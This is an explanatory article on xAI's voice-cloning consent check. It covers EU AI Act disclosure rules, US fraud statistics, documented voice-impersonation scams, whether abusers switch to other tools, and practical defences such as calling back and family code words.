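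The EU's AI Act adds rules about disclosure, which apply to companies outside the EU if people inside it use what their systems produce. There are three duties that matter for a cloned voice:

- **Conversations:** the company that supplies a voice agent must design it so that callers know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.
- **Hidden marks:** the company that supplies a speech generator must mark its audio in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible.
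- **Deepfakes:** whoever uses AI to create audio that resembles a real person and could pass as authentic must disclose that it is artificial. For clearly artistic, satirical or fictional work, a less intrusive notice is enough.

The first and last of these have applied since 2 August 2026. The duty to mark audio has applied since the same date to systems that reached the market on or after it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving older systems until 2 February 2027 to comply. Custom Voices dates from May 2026, so such an extension could cover it, though Grok Voice 3.0, released in October, might count as a new system. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

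xAI's share of the work would be to build the marks into its audio and to design its agents so that callers know what they are talking to. Its documentation mentions no watermark in generated speech. The customer would have to label a clone used in, say, an advertisement for European listeners. A chief executive's keynote in a cloned voice, one of the uses xAI suggests, would probably need such a label in Berlin even though the executive had agreed to every word, because the rule protects the audience as well as the speaker.

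## How much misuse can one company's check prevent?

xAI's check can keep some people from cloning a voice through xAI, but they can still use another company's service or run a cloning model on their own computer. How much harm it prevents therefore depends on how much fraud involves cloned voices in the first place, and on how many of the people it turns away give up.

### What the fraud figures count

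In an imposter scam, a criminal poses as someone else, such as a bank, a government office or a relative. Americans filed more than a million reports of these scams in 2025 and put their losses at $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). About four in five people who reported one had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026).

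The FTC attributes nearly $1 billion of the losses to criminals posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government. It does not separate cloned voices from human callers, emails or texts, and many of the scams involve no voice. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, identifies text messages as the most common way for fraudsters to make contact. Texts about unpaid road tolls contributed to a 40% rise in reports of government imposters.

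The FBI comes closer to an official count because it now labels complaints that mention AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 such complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
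| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All types, including others | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The label covers chatbot messages, fake profiles and video as well as voices, and the FBI gives no total for cloned voices alone. The nearest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. Other categories in the table also include cloned voices, for example when a fake chief executive orders a payment or a fake celebrity recommends an investment.

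All these figures are probably too low. The FBI believes many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved, and most victims of fraud never report it. The FTC's testimony cites research in which only 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts true losses from online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported amount. If that range held for distress scams, they would have cost $35 million to $125 million, though people may be more likely to report a fake kidnapping than a bad purchase.

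Surveys suggest that cloned calls are far more common, but they depend on people recognising a clone. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026) told senators about a 2024 survey by Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls. The survey estimated that 26% of people in Britain had received a call with a deepfake voice in the previous year. Since listeners often mistake clones for people and people for clones, this figure may reflect people's suspicions as much as the actual number of cloned calls.

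### A fake kidnapping and a fake president

In May 2026, a stranger phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and claimed to have kidnapped her adult daughter, Sarah. The caller said there was "someone here that you need to talk to", according to Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026). Del Mastro then heard a voice she took to be Sarah's.

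The ordeal lasted five and a half hours. The caller blamed a Mexican drug cartel and demanded a ransom, and Del Mastro sent $5,400 before she found out her daughter was safe. "It was absolutely her voice," she told senators in July, IANS (2026) reported.

No published account names a voice-cloning tool, and the criminals may not have used one. Good Morning America called the AI "suspected", while the witness list for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) describes her as the victim of an "AI-enabled scam". Her testimony is good evidence that the voice was convincing but weaker evidence of how the criminals produced it, because fake kidnappers had human accomplices cry for help long before voice cloning existed.

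Even a conviction may not establish how scammers made a voice. In letters published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims believed that AI had imitated their relatives. The theft was a crime regardless of how the callers made the voices, so prosecutors probably had little need to identify the software.

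In the best-documented political case, thousands of New Hampshire residents received an automated call before the state's January 2024 presidential primary, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A magician from New Orleans said a Democratic operative had paid him to make it, and Biometric Update names ElevenLabs as the company implicated. The Federal Communications Commission fined the operative $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

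xAI's console should usually stop a clone like this one, because recordings of Biden are unlikely to contain the passphrase. A good artificial copy of his voice might pass, but anyone who already has one has less need of xAI.

No report of fraud or impersonation with Custom Voices seems to have appeared since its launch in May 2026. This is weak evidence that the check works. Few people may have tried to get past it, and misuse could easily go unattributed, because a victim cannot tell from a phone call which company's software produced the voice and xAI documents no watermark that would help.

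Two senators asked xAI about scams before it sold voice cloning. Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to xAI and other AI companies in December 2025 to ask about their anti-scam measures, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hassan's letters about cloned voices followed in April 2026, two weeks before Custom Voices launched. They went to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

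### The case that abusers will go elsewhere

Anyone with a suitable computer can clone a voice without asking a company. Zyphra's ZONOS3-Mini, Resemble AI's Chatterbox and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS are all free to download, and compressed versions of ZONOS3-Mini run on a laptop. Each model copies a voice from a short clip, and none checks whether the speaker agreed. A developer could add a check, but users who have the code could remove it. They can also remove the code that watermarks Chatterbox's output.

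One company's check may prevent little misuse. Resemble AI, for example, was one of two companies in the Consumer Reports test that required a specific phrase, but people who fail its check can download its free model instead.

Other hosted services are easier still. ElevenLabs' instant cloning apparently requires only that the user tick a box, and Hassan's letters cite a 2024 investigation by the news outlet Proof of eight cloning platforms, most of which made little or no attempt to confirm consent. The choice has narrowed slightly since then, because Speechify now requires customers who clone through its API to record a phrase.

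Criminals don't need xAI's live agent to hold a conversation either. Real-time voice conversion makes a criminal sound like someone else as they speak, so a caller posing as a relative can answer the victim's questions. The security company NCC Group reported in September 2025 that the necessary tools were within reach of people "with even limited technical and financial means".

Fraud with cloned voices is also older than most of these products. Hassan's letters describe a manager at a British energy company who wired more than $240,000 in 2019 on the orders of someone impersonating the boss, and a Hong Kong bank manager who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 for someone impersonating a client.

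A consent check can't stop fraud that doesn't involve imitating a particular person. Someone posing as a bank's fraud department or a tax office needs only a professional-sounding voice. xAI's ready-made voices would do, and customers can use them without passing either check. xAI would have to catch this kind of fraud by monitoring the speech that customers generate.

### Why a check can still reduce harm

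Those alternatives take more effort than xAI's console, where a user can record a voice, give it to an agent and connect the agent to a phone number. A criminal who builds the same thing from free parts has to set up the cloning model, speech recognition, a language model and a telephone connection, and make them respond fast enough for a call. An organised gang can do that or pay someone who can, but an angry former partner or a teenager with a grudge may not bother.

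Price makes less difference. At xAI's rate of $0.08 a minute, a live agent could have talked to Del Mastro for the whole five and a half hours for $26.40, and she paid $5,400. A free model would add little to the criminals' profit, so they would choose one to avoid the check or to stay anonymous.

Someone who wants to stay anonymous has good reason to avoid a hosted service. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user in South Carolina whom it accuses of using the chatbot to make child sexual abuse material. xAI says in its court filing that at least 244 users have been arrested with its help, according to *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026). Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record of that use with a provider.

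But voice fraud is harder to trace. Companies can recognise an illegal image from its content, but "Mum, I need help" is an ordinary sentence until someone uses it in a scam. The account may also not reveal who the scammer is. The Consumer Federation of America alleges in its draft complaint that people can open Speechify accounts under false identities. Even if xAI has the right name, a criminal overseas may not fear an American lawsuit.

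The FTC has faced the same problem. It told Congress that foreign scammers are difficult and expensive to pursue, so it also acts against American companies that unlawfully help them. In one project, it sent more than 30 warning letters to internet phone companies that were carrying illegal calls from abroad. It credits the project with "significantly disrupting" the scams. The FTC does not say how many scammers then looked for other carriers, but its strategy rests on the assumption that making them look is worthwhile.

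A simple formula shows what the argument turns on. Let *s* be the share of all harmful cloning that would happen on a company's service without a check, *b* the share of those attempts that the check blocks, and *d* the share of blocked abusers who go on to do the same harm with another tool. Then:

reduction in total harm = *s* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

These examples use invented numbers:

| Who has a check | *s* | *b* | *d* | Reduction in total harm |
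|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with few abusers | 5% | 90% | 80% | 0.9% |
| One company with many abusers | 40% | 90% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Every hosted service | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |

In the last row, *d* is lower because someone whom one service refuses can't just switch to another. xAI's check would therefore prevent more misuse if its competitors had equally strict ones. A better check alone wouldn't help much, since even a perfect one would raise the reduction in the first row only from 0.9% to 1%.

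### Does abuse move between services?

No published study seems to have tracked whether people turned away by one voice-cloning service then used another. The closest evidence is about images, and some of it concerns xAI.

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, people used Grok on a large scale to undress real women in photographs or put them in sexual scenes without their consent. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, according to The Condia's *I’m Not Aware*. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then promised to block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such material. This record is a reason to want independent tests of the voice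 check instead of relying on xAI's assurances. It doesn't show that the voice check fails, because the console, unlike the image tool, requires the person being copied to take part.

Free image generators had been able to make similar pictures for years, but the abuse surged when Grok made it easy. Fortune cites a researcher's estimate that X had become the most prolific site for deepfakes that week. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* also links Grok to most of those attacks. Many of the people responsible therefore probably used Grok because it was convenient, and would not have installed another tool.

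The comparison with voice fraud is imperfect. Grok could post its pictures directly to an audience on X, which a downloaded model can't do, but a scam call needs only one listener. Fraudsters also make money, so they have more reason to get around a consent check. The check is therefore likely to prevent more pranks and harassment than organised fraud.

### Defences that work whatever tool made the voice

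The simplest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person back on a number you already have. This works however good the clone is, because it relies on the phone number and not the voice. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* advises people who can't reach the person to try someone else who might know what is happening. Criminals can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but that doesn't redirect calls the victim makes. To intercept those, they would have to take over the person's number, for example through a "SIM swap", which moves the number to a phone they control. The FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025.

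Ferraro describes a 2020 case in which a Pennsylvania lawyer was about to send $9,000 in bail money after a call in what he later believed was a clone of his son's voice. He stopped only because his real son happened to phone.

Calling back is hardest in a case like Del Mastro's, where the parent believes hanging up could get a child killed. A second person can make that call while the parent stays on the line. Families can also agree on a secret word in advance, as the voice researcher recommends in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). A real relative might forget the word under stress, so a wrong answer isn't proof of a scam, but it is a good reason to check before paying. Families also need to keep the word off social media, where criminals look for material.

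Companies can require the same precaution. An employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and others, then sent the equivalent of $25.6 million in 15 transfers. A rule requiring staff to confirm large payments by calling a number already on file would have given Arup a chance to stop the transfers, even though the faces and voices had convinced the employee.

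Banks can remove one use for a cloned voice by no longer accepting voices as proof of identity. Hassan's letters cite reports by Vice in 2023 and the BBC in 2024 of cloned voices getting past banks' voice checks. OpenAI recommended in March 2024 that banks phase out these checks, but there seems to be no public count of how many have. A bank could instead ask customers to approve requests in its app, though those without a smartphone would need another method.

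That would protect an account from a stranger with a cloned voice, but not when a scammer has deceived the customer. Some of the costliest scams in the FTC's data begin with a fake security alert, often claiming to be from a bank, that persuades people to move their own money, supposedly to protect it. The customer would pass any identity check, so the bank would need to check the payment itself, for example by delaying a large transfer to a new recipient.
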